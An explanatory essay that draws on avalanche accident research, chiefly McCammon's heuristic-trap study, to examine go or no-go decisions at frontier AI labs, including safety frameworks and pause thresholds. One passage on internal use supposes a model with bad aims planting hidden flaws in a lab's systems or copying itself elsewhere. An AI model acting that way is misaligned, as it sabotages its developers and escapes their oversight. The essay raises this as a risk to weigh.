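# What avalanche accident research teaches about go or no-go decisions at frontier AI labs

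## Avalanche hazard, frontier labs and the decision to stop

Avalanche accident researchers study how people come to be on a slope when it slides, especially why trained and experienced groups go onto slopes with obvious signs of danger. They rely mostly on accident reports, along with surveys and field measurements of snow. Guides and climbers have developed rules for turning back. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a similar kind of decision when they choose whether to train, use or release a more powerful model. They are unsure how large the danger is, the harm could be permanent, and rivals are working towards the same goal.

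Travellers in avalanche terrain and frontier AI labs both face go or no-go decisions, which are choices to proceed or stop at a point after which any resulting harm can't be undone. Applying the avalanche findings to labs is still an argument by analogy that needs testing. The avalanche studies covered people travelling on snow, not executives or engineers, and a pattern that holds for a group of six friends may not hold for a company with a board and a legal department.

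### How a slab avalanche releases

Dry-snow slab avalanches are the main avalanche threat to people. A slab is a cohesive layer of snow, and it becomes dangerous when it lies on a weak layer, typically one made of angular or feathery crystals that bond poorly. *Avalanche Release 101* (Schweizer, Reuter and colleagues, 2016) divides the release into four stages. First, a crack forms in the weak layer. Once the crack reaches a critical length, the energy stored in the loaded snow is enough to extend it without any new push. The crack then spreads rapidly through the weak layer across the slope, for ten metres to several hundred according to the reference entry *Slab Avalanche Release*. Finally, the slab tears away at its edges and, if the slope is steep enough to overcome friction, slides.

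When an avalanche releases naturally, new or windblown snow adds load slowly, and bonds break over minutes or hours before a crack forms. A moving skier applies a fast, concentrated load that can break the weak layer directly, without this slow stage. To measure how long a crack must be before it spreads by itself, researchers isolate a column of snow and saw along the weak layer until the crack runs ahead of the saw. Schweizer and colleagues report that most such tests give a critical length of 20 to 40 centimetres, which is about the size of the patch of snow that one skier loads. In a simple brittle material, the critical length shrinks with the square of the stress, so doubling the load would quarter the crack length required, though layered snow does not follow this formula exactly.

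The stress a skier puts on the snow fades quickly with depth, and hard layers spread it out. One person may therefore cross above a deeply buried weak layer without effect, while the next starts a crack a few metres away where the slab is thinner. The crack can even start on flat ground and run into steeper terrain above. According to the National Weather Service's *Social Media* safety messages, someone in the victim's party triggers 90% of fatal avalanches. In most fatal cases, then, the decision to go onto the slope is part of the cause.

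The review *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients* puts survival at 96% for people whose head and chest stay above the snow. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* (Rauch, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,643 people whose head and chest were buried, of whom 53% survived. Their estimated chance of survival was 91% after ten minutes of burial, 76% after fifteen and 31% after thirty, with wide margins of error around the last two. The median time to dig a victim out was ten minutes for companions and ninety for organised rescue teams. A party that has made a mistake therefore has about ten minutes to rescue anyone buried, and can do so only if somebody is still on the surface with a shovel. In the review *Causes of death and types of injuries of avalanche fatalities*, 72% of the autopsied victims died of asphyxia and another 18% died of injuries, which faster digging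 does little to prevent.

### Ratings, watches and warnings

Forecasters in North America rate avalanche danger on a five-level scale that combines the likelihood of avalanches with their size and distribution. The wording below condenses Parks Canada's *North American public avalanche danger scale*.

| Level | Avalanches triggered by people | Size and distribution | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Extreme | Certain | Large to very large in many areas | Avoid all avalanche terrain |
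| 4 High | Very likely | Large in many areas, or very large in specific areas | Travel in avalanche terrain not recommended |
| 3 Considerable | Likely | Small in many areas, large in specific areas, or very large in isolated areas | Careful snowpack evaluation, cautious route-finding, conservative decisions |
| 2 Moderate | Possible | Small in specific areas, or large in isolated areas | Evaluate snow and terrain carefully |
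| 1 Low | Unlikely | Small, in isolated areas or extreme terrain | Watch for unstable snow on isolated features |

The American reference entry *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale* describes the increase in danger between levels as exponential, so the evenly spaced level numbers are misleading. The size of the increase is uncertain. *Simple calculations of avalanche risk for backcountry skiing* (Jamieson, Schweizer and Shea, 2009) used a survey of 23 experts, whose answers implied that the odds of triggering a slide rise roughly tenfold with each level. The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter had estimated a doubling, and data from the Austrian Tyrol were closer to his estimate.

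Avalanche watches and warnings, terms borrowed from weather forecasting, are separate alerts for the worst periods. Forecasters issue a watch when conditions will probably meet the criteria for a warning within the next 24 hours (*Avalanche Watch*). They issue a warning when very dangerous conditions are imminent or already present, usually with danger at High or Extreme. In an example from the Utah Avalanche Center's *Avalanche Watches and Warnings*, a storm is due tomorrow afternoon. Forecasters issue a watch today and replace it with a warning on the morning of the storm if the forecast still holds.

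A party cannot decide from these products alone whether to cross a particular slope. A rating covers a region, usually by elevation band, and the stability of any single slope inside it stays unknown. According to *Avalanche Hazard Assessment* (Schweizer, Mitterer and Reuter, 2024), the party must make a yes-or-no decision from an informed guess at a probability that is "in any case a small number". None of the methods the paper discusses, whether based on rules or on reading the snow, gives an accurate yes-or-no answer.

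The small number is consistent with the scale, which calls human-triggered avalanches "likely" at Considerable. The scale describes a whole region, where many people may cross many slopes in a day, so the odds for one person on one slope can still be low.

### Why quiet days teach the wrong lesson

The survey used by Jamieson and colleagues asked about a skier making fresh tracks straight through a trigger zone, a place where an avalanche could start, without skilled route choice. For danger rated Considerable, they calculated one death per 20,000 to 200,000 such zones skied. They assumed that a triggered avalanche catches the skier 40% of the time, and their calculation implies that it kills a little over 1% of those it catches. Dividing the death rate by these two probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 of triggering a potentially fatal avalanche. One release in 200 crossings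 is therefore a plausible rate for a dangerous slope.

If each crossing has a chance *p* of releasing the slope, and crossings are independent, the chance of *n* crossings without a release is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 200:

- 50 crossings pass without incident about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78);
- 200 crossings pass without incident about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Someone who makes five such crossings a day, ten days a winter, will probably get through the winter without triggering an avalanche. More than a third of such people will get through four winters without triggering one. Since most people who do trigger one escape, about two thirds will finish four winters without ever being caught. These figures rest on the crude assumption that crossings are independent, when in fact snow changes from day to day and repeated runs on one slope are related. But the general pattern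 holds, and for a long time a bad decision will usually be followed by a safe run.

A clean record also does little to separate good judgement from bad. Suppose a second skier picks slopes ten times safer, at 1 in 2,000. That skier has about a 98% chance of completing 50 crossings without a release, against 78% for the first, so both will most likely end the winter with clean records. The philosopher Philip Ebert illustrates the point in *Know Your Own Competence* (2015) using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In his example, an incompetent but not reckless skier has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught over ten years, and a competent one 1 in 50. If you think a stranger has a 20% chance of being competent, and she tells you that she has skied for ten years without being caught, your estimate should rise only to about 21.4%. Ebert stresses that the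 inputs are assumptions. Being caught repeatedly, by contrast, is decent evidence of incompetence.

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgement, called this kind of situation a wicked learning environment, one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate and ties outcomes to the judgements that led to them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the case of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts kept coming true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. More generally, Hogarth and his colleagues compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person later has to predict, and they call the environment wicked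 when the two differ systematically, for instance because failures have dropped out of the sample.

Ebert calls snow "wicked", and the label fits, but only partly because of the 1-in-200 arithmetic. Rare events and small samples would mislead people even in a fair lottery, but someone who kept records for long enough could work out the odds. On snow, a skier who crosses safely also doesn't learn how close the slope came to failing, and people killed by their decisions add nothing to the experience of those who go on skiing.

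*Mr. Magoos, Puckerface, and Developing Expert Intuition in Avalanche Terrain* (Reardon, 2014) describes a video that shows how little can separate a safe run from an avalanche. On Puckerface, a steep slope near Jackson Hole, Wyoming, a skier finishes a run to cheers. Ten minutes later a snowboarder starts down the same face and makes one hard turn, and the whole slope breaks several feet deep. The snowboarder escapes. If nobody had followed, the first skier could reasonably have gone home believing that the assessment had been right. Over many such days, that belief can become a heuristic trap, a rule of thumb that usually works but gives a badly wrong impression of a particular hazard.

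Skill does help in managing avalanche danger. *Skier triggering of backcountry avalanches with skilled route selection* (Sinickas, Haegeli and Jamieson, 2015) examined two winters of reports from 11 Canadian helicopter and snowcat skiing operations, covering about 4,300 occasions when a guided group skied in an elevation band with a known danger rating. In the preliminary results, the rate of triggering was similar from Low to High, which suggests that the guides offset the higher danger by choosing gentler or safer ground. However, these guides get feedback from their companies' daily hazard assessments and the reports the companies exchange, so they do not depend on their own luck for it. Reardon recommends a simpler version for private parties, who can ask at the end of the day, "did we get it done, or did we get away with it?"

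### Deciding before the moment comes

If experience corrects people slowly or not at all, one remedy is to make the decision earlier, when they are calmer. Under a turnaround rule, a party sets a time or condition before departure at which it must turn back, wherever it is. This is a form of precommitment, which means binding a later choice because one expects to judge worse when it comes.

The standard illustration is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore any order to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as the model of a person who knows that their reason will fail and plans around it. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier studied commitments directed at other people, arguing in *The Strategy of Conflict*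 (1960) that giving up an option can strengthen a bargainer because the other side must then adjust. A company's promise to stop could restrain its own later judgement or change what its rivals expect.

Ulysses made his decision early, but he also made sure that he could not reach the knots and that his crew had orders not to listen to him. A climber who writes a turnaround time on the back of a glove has only made the decision early, and can still ignore it.

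Binding rules also produce false stops, which are halts when going on would have been safe. On the 1-in-200 slope, a rule that forbids every crossing will produce a false stop 199 times out of 200. The party that turned around sees an intact slope and perhaps other people's tracks down it, so the rule can look foolish for years before it saves anyone. Wicked feedback therefore undermines good rules as well as reinforcing bad decisions.

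### Where a frontier lab decides

A lab makes several go or no-go decisions about the same model. These decisions differ in how much the lab can undo afterward, and stopping an activity does not necessarily reverse its effects.

The first is the start of a large training run. The company can halt the run and delete the result, though it would lose money and time. Until then, the main risks are that someone steals the weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) or that a model with access to other computer systems during training takes harmful actions.

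Internal use comes next, often well before the public hears of the model. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments. The lab can switch the model off at any time, but code it wrote may already be running in the company's systems. In the worst case, a model with bad aims could have planted hidden flaws in those systems or copied itself elsewhere.

A lab can release a model in two ways. If customers reach the model through the company's servers, the lab can later withdraw it or tighten its filters, although it cannot recall instructions the model has already given to someone planning an attack. If the lab publishes the weights for download, copies spread and the lab cannot get them back. Publishing the weights is the nearest equivalent to the skier's first turn. At the other decision points, reversing course becomes harder gradually, which leaves more room to stop late but also makes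 it harder to say which step was irreversible.

Labs set out how they will make go or no-go decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. Anthropic (2023) issued an early one, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A framework may include a pause threshold, which is a test result, capability or missing safeguard, named in advance, at which the lab is to stop training or release. The threshold is similar to a climber's turnaround rule, but a capability is harder to measure than the time of day. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached one of the company's thresholds.

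Frontier models are already very capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete about half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need, and the length models can manage has risen quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train models at or near the frontier, so a lab that stops cannot assume that the others will wait.

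## McCammon's study of 715 avalanche accidents

Ian McCammon, a mechanical engineer who taught avalanche courses in his spare time, wanted to know why trained people go onto slopes they have learned to recognise as dangerous. His most influential paper on the question, *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004), examines 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. Its results on training are the most relevant to frontier labs, which rely on the judgement of the experts they employ.

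### From four heuristics to six

McCammon built his dataset over several years. Rosalsky reports in *Behavioral Science in the Backcountry* that McCammon spent days at a time in the archive of the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, coding paper reports by hand. His first paper from this work, *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, came out in 2000 and covered 546 accidents, 344 of which had enough detail to establish the victims' training. For each party, he counted signs of hazard and precautions, such as carrying rescue beacons, agreeing on a plan and exposing as few people as possible at once. He then divided the number of hazard signs by one plus the number of precautions to get a rough measure of relative risk.

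The typical untrained party in that paper faced 2.1 signs of danger and took 1.1 precautions, for a relative risk of 1.0. The typical party with advanced training also faced 2.1 signs but took 3.4 precautions, which lowered its relative risk to about 0.5. So the best-trained victims had prepared better but had not chosen safer ground or safer days. Parties with basic training faced the most signs, at 2.6. Some of the precautions, such as carrying beacons and shovels, help only after someone is buried.

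Two years later, McCammon's *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002) tested four heuristics: familiarity, social proof, commitment and scarcity. Social proof means treating other people's behaviour as evidence that an action is safe, and scarcity means valuing an opportunity more because others may take it first. The abstract reports 598 accidents, while *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* (Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the study's total as 622.

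*When rules of thumb betray us* (Tanous, 2003), an Idaho newspaper column, relays some of the study's figures. In 69% of the accidents, the victims knew the slope very well. In 204 of the 598, the slope already had tracks on it, and in 21% the person who set off the avalanche was not the first one down. Taking tracks as proof that a slope would hold would have been wrong in all 204 cases, but accident figures can't show how often it would have been right.

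By 2004 McCammon had data on more accidents and a list of six heuristics. He added acceptance and the expert halo, and renamed commitment "consistency". The cue for consistency is goal commitment, a group's attachment to an objective it has already started to pursue. He replaced social proof with social facilitation, the tendency of people to take more risk around others if they are confident of their skills and less if they are not. Social proof involves inferring something, rightly or wrongly, from what other people do, while social facilitation requires only their presence. Avalanche teachers have since blurred this difference, and McCammon himself ended his list with "social proof" when Shaul and Mann spoke to him in 2016 for *Ian McCammon Interview, Part 2*.

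### Seven signs of danger

A trap cue is an observable circumstance that might trigger a heuristic trap. McCammon reasoned that if a trap had distorted a party's judgement, the party should have accepted more obvious danger than a similar party without the cue. To compare parties, he gave each accident an exposure score from zero to seven by counting the hazard signs present beforehand. He chose signs that victims, witnesses and rescuers could all have seen, so that the score would depend less on who wrote the report.

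| Hazard sign | What counted | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious path | Visible start zone, track or damaged tree line, or a known avalanche path | 82% |
| Recent loading | More than 15 cm of snowfall, or wind loading, in the last 48 hours | 66% |
| Terrain trap | Cliffs, gullies or dense trees that made the slide more severe | 58% |
| Posted hazard | Regional rating of Considerable, High or Extreme | 55% |
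| Recent avalanches | In the immediate area in the last 48 hours | 35% |
| Thaw instability | Rain or above-freezing air at the time | 20% |
| Instability signs | Collapsing, cracking, hollow sounds or poor stability tests | 17% |

Almost three quarters of the accidents had three or more signs, and no accident was known to lack all seven. The percentages add up to an average of 3.3 signs per accident. The true average is probably higher, because the total includes accidents whose reports gave very little detail. Rosalsky quotes McCammon as putting the average at five.

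Two of the signs, the obvious path and the terrain trap, are features of the ground, so a gully below a well-known avalanche path scores two even on the safest day of the winter. A score of three is therefore more informative than it looks, because it requires at least one sign from the weather, the snow or the forecast that day.

### Training did not lower the score

McCammon could judge training from the reports in 484 accidents, and he classed each party by its most skilled member. In 34% of these accidents, nobody showed any awareness of avalanche hazard. In another 24%, somebody was generally aware of it, but the party took no precautions. In 28%, the most skilled member had basic formal training, roughly a two-day course, and in 15%, extensive training. The average age rose from 24 in the untrained parties to between 33 and 34 in those with extensive training, so the accidents did not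 mainly involve reckless young people.

Exposure scores did not fall significantly from one level of avalanche training to the next. More than 40% of parties included someone who had learned to recognise and avoid avalanche hazards, and around two thirds of parties knew about the danger and went ahead.

Accident records leave out people who used their training to turn back, so these results don't show that avalanche courses are useless. McCammon suggests that the trained victims used what they knew to enter avalanche terrain on days when they would otherwise have stayed out. The training categories are also a little circular. A party counted as "basic" only if it had consciously managed the group's exposure before the accident, so the label describes what people did that day as well as what they had studied.

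Party size had a separate effect. Accidents involving people alone or parties of six to ten had significantly more hazard signs than those involving parties of four or of more than ten.

### The six cues

For each heuristic, McCammon split the accidents by whether the cue was present and compared the exposure scores.

| Cue | Cue present | Cue absent | Where the difference was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
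| Familiarity | 211 parties in familiar terrain | 56 in unfamiliar terrain | Advanced training |
| Goal commitment | 253 highly committed | 138 with low commitment | Parties of more than four |
| Acceptance | 109 mixed-gender | 371 all-male | Aware of the hazard but without formal training |
| Expert halo | 133 with a clear leader | 465 with no leader, or unclear | Leaders with little or no training |
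| Social facilitation | 211 had met other people | 97 had met nobody | Higher with formal training, lower without |
| Scarcity | 31 heading for an untracked slope | 180 heading for a tracked one | Parties of three or four |

In all six comparisons, the parties with the cue had significantly higher scores overall, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference at most one time in twenty. McCammon also reported "marginally significant" results for smaller groups, using a threshold of one in ten. Six cues at four levels of training make 24 comparisons, and two or three of those would meet the looser threshold by chance even if the cues had no effect. The overall results therefore deserve more weight than any single entry in the last column.

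**Familiarity.** People save effort by doing in a familiar place whatever they did there before, which works until the hazard changes in a place that otherwise stays the same. Parties with advanced training had clearly lower scores in unfamiliar terrain than in familiar terrain, where their scores were about as high as those of parties with little or no training.

**Goal commitment.** A highly committed party was actively pursuing a stated goal, or felt pressed by approaching darkness or some other constraint. Parties with low commitment were out for routine recreation. McCammon found no significant difference in posted hazard ratings between the two groups. This counts against the objection that fresh snow, which both attracts committed skiers and loads the slopes, explains the committed parties' higher scores. Goal commitment is therefore one of the better-supported cues in the paper, at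 least against this objection.

**Acceptance** is the wish to do things that will win notice or approval from people one likes. McCammon tested only one form of it, men's behaviour in the presence of women. Parties that included women had higher scores, and his explanation is that some men took more risk to impress them. He did not think the women were responsible, since they were slightly less likely than men to be caught and seemed to avoid the parties where the chance of being caught was highest. His explanation fits experiments on men's behaviour in other settings, but the accident reports contain no direct evidence of what the men were thinking.

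In the **expert halo**, companions may credit a leader with avalanche skill because the leader is older, more assertive or a better skier. Untrained parties with a leader had higher scores than untrained parties without one, which presumably made decisions by discussion. Leaders with avalanche training did not do significantly worse than trained groups deciding by consensus. The leader's disadvantage also grew with group size. However, the comparison group of 465 includes parties whose leadership was unclear. Reports too vague to identify a leader probably also omit some hazard signs, which would lower that group's scores for reasons unrelated to leadership.

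Rosalsky describes a February 1992 accident that shows deference to a leader more clearly. Mark Yates, the avalanche forecaster for the Moab area of Utah, led five other skiers towards a steep-sided bowl. He was an expert skier but new to forecasting. Two of the group had taken an avalanche class only weeks before and called the destination dangerous. On the way, the group saw a recent slide and felt the snow crack and collapse. Yates kept insisting they would be fine on the gentle ground. The two who had objected most were breaking trail when the slopes above avalanched, and four of the six died, including Yates.

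**Social facilitation.** Parties that had met other people had higher scores overall than parties that had met nobody, but the direction of the effect depended on training. After a meeting, scores went up for parties with formal training and down for those without it, though the drop held only by the looser standard. McCammon regarded this split as strong evidence for social facilitation. If people had instead taken the presence of others as a sign of safety, as social proof predicts, scores should also have gone up for untrained parties, who had the least knowledge of their own to rely on.

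To test the effect of **scarcity**, McCammon took the 211 parties that had met others and compared those heading for untracked snow with those heading for a slope with tracks. The parties heading for untracked snow had ignored more warning signs. Among parties that had met nobody, tracks made no measurable difference, so the effect seems to come from possible competition for fresh snow and not from fresh snow alone.

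The posted avalanche hazard was also significantly higher, on average, when the scarcity cue was present. This is because a big storm produces the powder that skiers want while adding load to the weak layers beneath it. The powder is best before anyone has skied it, which is also before the snow has had time to settle, so scarcity is the trap most likely to tempt people when the danger is high. Waiting a day would usually reduce the danger, but someone else would get the first tracks.

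It also weakens the test, because posted hazard and recent loading are two of the seven signs in the exposure score, so parties out after a storm will score higher whatever their state of mind. McCammon could use the hazard ratings to rule out that explanation for goal commitment, but for scarcity the ratings support it. The untracked group also had only 31 parties, so the scarcity result is suggestive at best.

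### Why the best-trained parties moved most

Untrained parties responded to hardly any of the cues except the presence of a leader. McCammon did not find this surprising, since people who can't recognise the hazard have no skill to neglect. Parties with advanced training had that skill and were cautious when the cues were absent, so their caution could drop further when the cues appeared. For these parties, familiar terrain and the presence of other people were together associated with an average of three to four more hazard signs, about half the scale.

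Familiarity and company are also the only two of the six cues that may indicate slightly safer snow. Regular traffic can break up weak layers, and someone who knows a slope may know where it tends to slide. An experienced skier could correctly learn that popular, familiar terrain is usually a bit safer, then still trust that rule on a day with fresh slides and a High danger rating. Wicked feedback would strengthen the habit every winter. McCammon suggests that beginners rely on social cues, while more experienced people come to rely on local knowledge and confidence in their ability to manage the hazard.

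Part of this pattern might not be psychological. If familiar slopes are somewhat safer, it takes worse conditions to cause an accident on them, so those accidents will show more hazard signs even if parties make the same decisions on familiar and unfamiliar terrain. This alone wouldn't explain why the pattern was so much stronger among advanced parties, but that result, the most striking in the paper, rests on a few dozen parties at most. The advanced group had only 72 accidents, and the reports established whether the terrain was familiar in only 267 of the 715 cases.

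### More cues, more danger

McCammon also tested whether the cues have a cumulative effect. For each accident, he counted the cues present and compared that count with the exposure score using Spearman's correlation. This method ranks the accidents by each number and measures how closely the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Training of the party | Correlation | Accidents |
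|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 164 |
| Aware | 0.34 | 114 |
| Basic | 0.35 | 134 |
| Advanced | 0.56 | 72 |
| All accidents | 0.42 | 715 |

Parties with more cues present tended to have accepted more signs of danger, though there were many exceptions. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is about 8% for untrained parties, 31% for those with advanced training, and 18% across all accidents. Even in the advanced group, most of the variation has some other source.

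McCammon cautioned that a thorough report will mention more cues and more hazard signs than a brief one, which produces a correlation even if the cues didn't affect anyone's decisions. This seems to have inflated the overall figure, which is higher than the figure for three of the four training levels and includes 231 accidents whose reports were too thin to establish the victims' training. McCammon argued that the steady rise with training is harder to dismiss as an artefact, and that seems fair, unless investigators wrote noticeably fuller reports when the victims were experts.

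### The death of Steve Carruthers

McCammon began this work after an accident involving his friend Steve Carruthers on 12 February 1995 on Gobblers Knob, a peak near Salt Lake City. Carruthers was 37 and a very experienced skier and climber. Weeks earlier, on a chairlift, he had told McCammon that his reckless days were over now that he had a young daughter.

The Snowy Torrents, a series of books on American avalanche accidents, gives the fullest account. Carruthers, James Paul and Marshall Denton planned to cross below the peak to a pass. The storm had left 22 inches of new snow at nearby Alta, and forecasters rated the danger High on slopes steeper than 35 degrees. At the ridge where the route divides, a party ahead of them had voted three to one for the lower line, which loses 300 feet of height but stays well away from the steep slopes. Carruthers and his friends saw that party's tracks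 going down but broke their own trail across the face.

They were among small aspens, on ground of 25 to 30 degrees, when an avalanche hit them from above. The Utah Avalanche Center's *Accident* (2024) reports that the slope that released was 37 degrees and that the slab was two feet deep and 125 feet wide. The avalanche carried all three into the trees. Paul dug himself partly free, and Denton broke a femur. When skiers from another party arrived about half an hour later, Carruthers was against a tree under one to two feet of snow, and they could not revive him.

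McCammon does not publish an exposure score for the accident, but by his definitions it would be at least three, counting recent loading, a posted rating of High, and trees that made the slide more harmful. A guidebook had warned that the traverse crosses steep avalanche paths, which would raise the score to four. Including a slide that a highway forecaster had triggered nearby about an hour earlier would raise it to five, though the three skiers may not have known about that slide.

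Several trap cues were present as well. The party had a clear objective and was two hours into the tour. The route was popular, and Carruthers had visited the area less than a week before. His friends thought he knew the route and avalanches better than they did. The party had met other skiers shortly before the slide, which McCammon counts as a cue for social facilitation and perhaps scarcity.

Accounts of that meeting differ. In McCammon's version, the two parties discussed the conditions and agreed that careful route choice was the key to safety. Herbert writes in *Heuristics Revealed* that they chatted for about five minutes and that a couple of the other skiers were uneasy about the fog. In the Wasatch Mountain Times' 1995 report, *Big Cottonwood Avalanche Was Unsuspicious Killer*, Larry Dunn of the other party remembered passing close enough to exchange greetings and thinking it "wasn't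 a good day for Gobbler's". Another member said his group had already settled on the low trail as the safest way.

In any of these versions, social proof is a poor explanation for the choice of route, because the tracks ahead led down to the safer line and so were evidence against crossing the face. Social facilitation remains possible, since it only requires that confident skiers had company. But nobody can test it on a single case, and the party that voted for the lower line had been out in the same storm on the same ground.

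Accounts also differ on how obvious the danger was. McCammon describes a group "surrounded by obvious signs of danger". The forecaster who investigated the site wrote that the danger "was not that obvious" and that he might have chosen the same objective. He thought he would have taken care on the main avalanche paths but might not have worried much about the minor slope that slid. He still criticised the choice of the higher route, as does The Snowy Torrents, which cites the rating, the wind and the heavy snowfall. This criticism holds even if the party could not have spotted the unstable slope, because it would have been safe on the lower route anyway.

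### What McCammon concluded

McCammon called his conclusions preliminary. Accident reports can show that a cue and a high exposure score occur together, but not that the cue caused the decision. Testing that in a controlled experiment would require putting people in front of real avalanche slopes and varying the cues. He also analysed each trap as if it worked independently, although six cues can combine in 63 ways. Finally, he studied only people caught in avalanches, who may be unusually prone to bad decisions. Johnson and colleagues later emphasised this last limitation.

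McCammon thought that teaching people about the psychological traps he had listed would probably not prevent many accidents. Trained victims had gone past recent slides and posted warnings that they knew how to interpret, so knowledge of psychology was also unlikely to change what people did. In 2002 he had already cited research suggesting that people who learn a list of common errors remain just as susceptible to them. Twelve years after the larger study, in *Ian McCammon Interview, Part 1*, he was still asking Shaul and Mann whether more information about human factors makes anyone safer.

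McCammon thought the victims lacked a way to apply their knowledge at the moment of decision. A heuristic gives a quick answer, and most of the time nothing bad follows. The careful analysis taught in avalanche courses is slow and often inconclusive, so a cold group at the top of a slope will tend to use a heuristic instead. He therefore wanted simple decision tools that people could use just as quickly. Even if they were imperfect, they needed to be more accurate than the social cues that most of the victims had apparently relied on.

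## How the heuristic-trap findings have held up

The main objection to McCammon's findings is that his data contain only accidents. To learn whether a circumstance makes accidents more likely, researchers also need to know how common it is on tours that end safely, and very few have counted those tours. Researchers have since tried to address this problem with experiments, trailhead counts and GPS tracks, and their results support some of the traps better than others.

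### The missing denominator

McCammon could tell in 267 accidents whether the party knew the terrain, and in 211 of them, or 79%, it did. That sounds like strong evidence against familiar terrain until one asks how much skiing happens there. If *f* is the share of all tours that go to familiar terrain, the accident rate per tour there, divided by the rate elsewhere, is

(0.79 / *f*) ÷ (0.21 / (1 − *f*)).

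| Share of tours in familiar terrain | Accident rate there, compared with unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times as high |
| 79% | The same |
| 90% | 0.4 times as high |

Nobody knows what share of all trips were on familiar terrain in the years McCammon studied. It could have been 90%, since many people ski close to home and return to places they like. Depending on that share, the same 211 accidents could mean that familiarity makes people careless or that local knowledge protects them. The 79% is also uncertain, because the reports on the other 448 accidents did not establish whether the terrain was familiar.

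Training raises the same problem. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who take avalanche courses are probably keener and tour more often, so they could turn up more often among the victims even if the courses work. If someone halves the risk of each day out but goes out twice as often, their chance of an accident each winter stays about the same. The argument applies to the heuristics too. If 99% of skiers use the same rule of thumb, nearly every accident report will describe someone using it, whether or not it is harmful.

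### Could safer slopes explain the exposure scores?

McCammon's main test compared the number of hazard signs in accidents with and without each cue, so it did not depend on these percentages or require a count of tours. But his data included a party only if the slope slid, so higher counts on familiar slopes could simply mean that those slopes take worse conditions to slide.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose parties behave identically everywhere. Out of 1,000 tours, 800 take place on quiet days with two hazard signs and 200 on stormy days with five. On an unfamiliar slope, the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 on a quiet day and 1 in 200 on a stormy one. We would then expect 0.8 accidents on quiet days and 1.0 on stormy days, and the average exposure score across those accidents would be 3.7.

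On the familiar slope, skiers have broken up the old weak layer, which cuts the chance of an accident on a quiet day to 1 in 5,000. A storm then buries their tracks under a new slab and raises the chance back to 1 in 200. The slope now has 0.16 accidents on quiet days and 1.0 on stormy days, and the average score rises to 4.6. In this example, familiar terrain is safer overall, but its accidents show almost one more warning sign on average, even though familiarity has not changed anyone's judgement.

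The explanation works only if traffic protects people more on quiet days than on stormy ones. If it halved the danger every day, the mix of accidents and the average score would stay the same. Greater protection on quiet days is physically plausible, but McCammon's data can't show whether it occurred.

Slope stability also seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Parties with advanced training had scores three to four signs higher when the terrain was familiar and they had also met other people. In the example above, the gap could not exceed 1.3 signs even if traffic prevented every quiet-day accident. If busy slopes were simply more stable, scores should also have risen among untrained parties that had met other people, but McCammon found that they fell. That fall was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence. Slope stability probably accounts for part of the familiarity result,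 but measuring how much would require records of safe tours.

### Vague terms and lost caveats

Johnson and colleagues also object that the traps are too loosely defined to test. "Familiar" could mean that one member of the party has skied the slope twice or that everyone has skied in the valley for years, and it could refer to the terrain or to that winter's snow. Social facilitation might require talking to other people or only seeing them, and a meeting might provoke competition or provide useful information. Scarcity might begin when two parties meet, when one of them sees tracks, or only when both happen. McCammon's "consistency" combines the wish to stick to an earlier decision with reluctance to waste effort already spent. The critics add that most of the six traps are biases, habits and group dynamics rather than heuristics, which are shortcuts that save mental effort.

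Loose definitions do not by themselves produce a false result. If investigators had classified parties as familiar or unfamiliar somewhat at random, the difference between the two groups would usually have shrunk. Using the list of traps to explain accidents afterwards is the greater danger. With six loosely defined categories, an instructor can find two or three traps in almost any accident, and the explanation will seem to confirm the theory.

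According to Johnson and colleagues, avalanche courses adopted the idea of heuristic traps but dropped the limits that McCammon had set on his conclusions. They think that teachers came to overstate how often people make such errors on ordinary tours, and that the focus on failed decisions may have drawn attention away from other causes. They judge the traps, as currently taught, to be of "negligible value" to teaching that aims to use the best available evidence.

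They judge McCammon himself less harshly. They call his work seminal because it made human decisions central to the study of avalanche accidents, and they blame researchers and educators for failing to scrutinise and extend it. Based on two experiments, they also accept that better-defined versions of some cues may influence choices.

### Asking skiers about imaginary slopes

In 2010, Furman, Shooter and Schumann recruited 266 people from introductory avalanche courses in the United States. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, each participant read six short descriptions of a tour and rated how likely they would be to ski a 33-degree slope. The researchers varied the danger rating and the six trap cues, and accounted for each person's general appetite for risk. Because they chose the combinations themselves, the results did not depend on which tours had ended in an accident.

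The danger rating had the largest effect. But people also said they were more likely to ski the slope if they knew it well, were committed to it, had a leader who suggested it, had met another party, or would be skiing untracked snow. Having women in the group made no difference, which counts against McCammon's acceptance trap, at least in self-reports.

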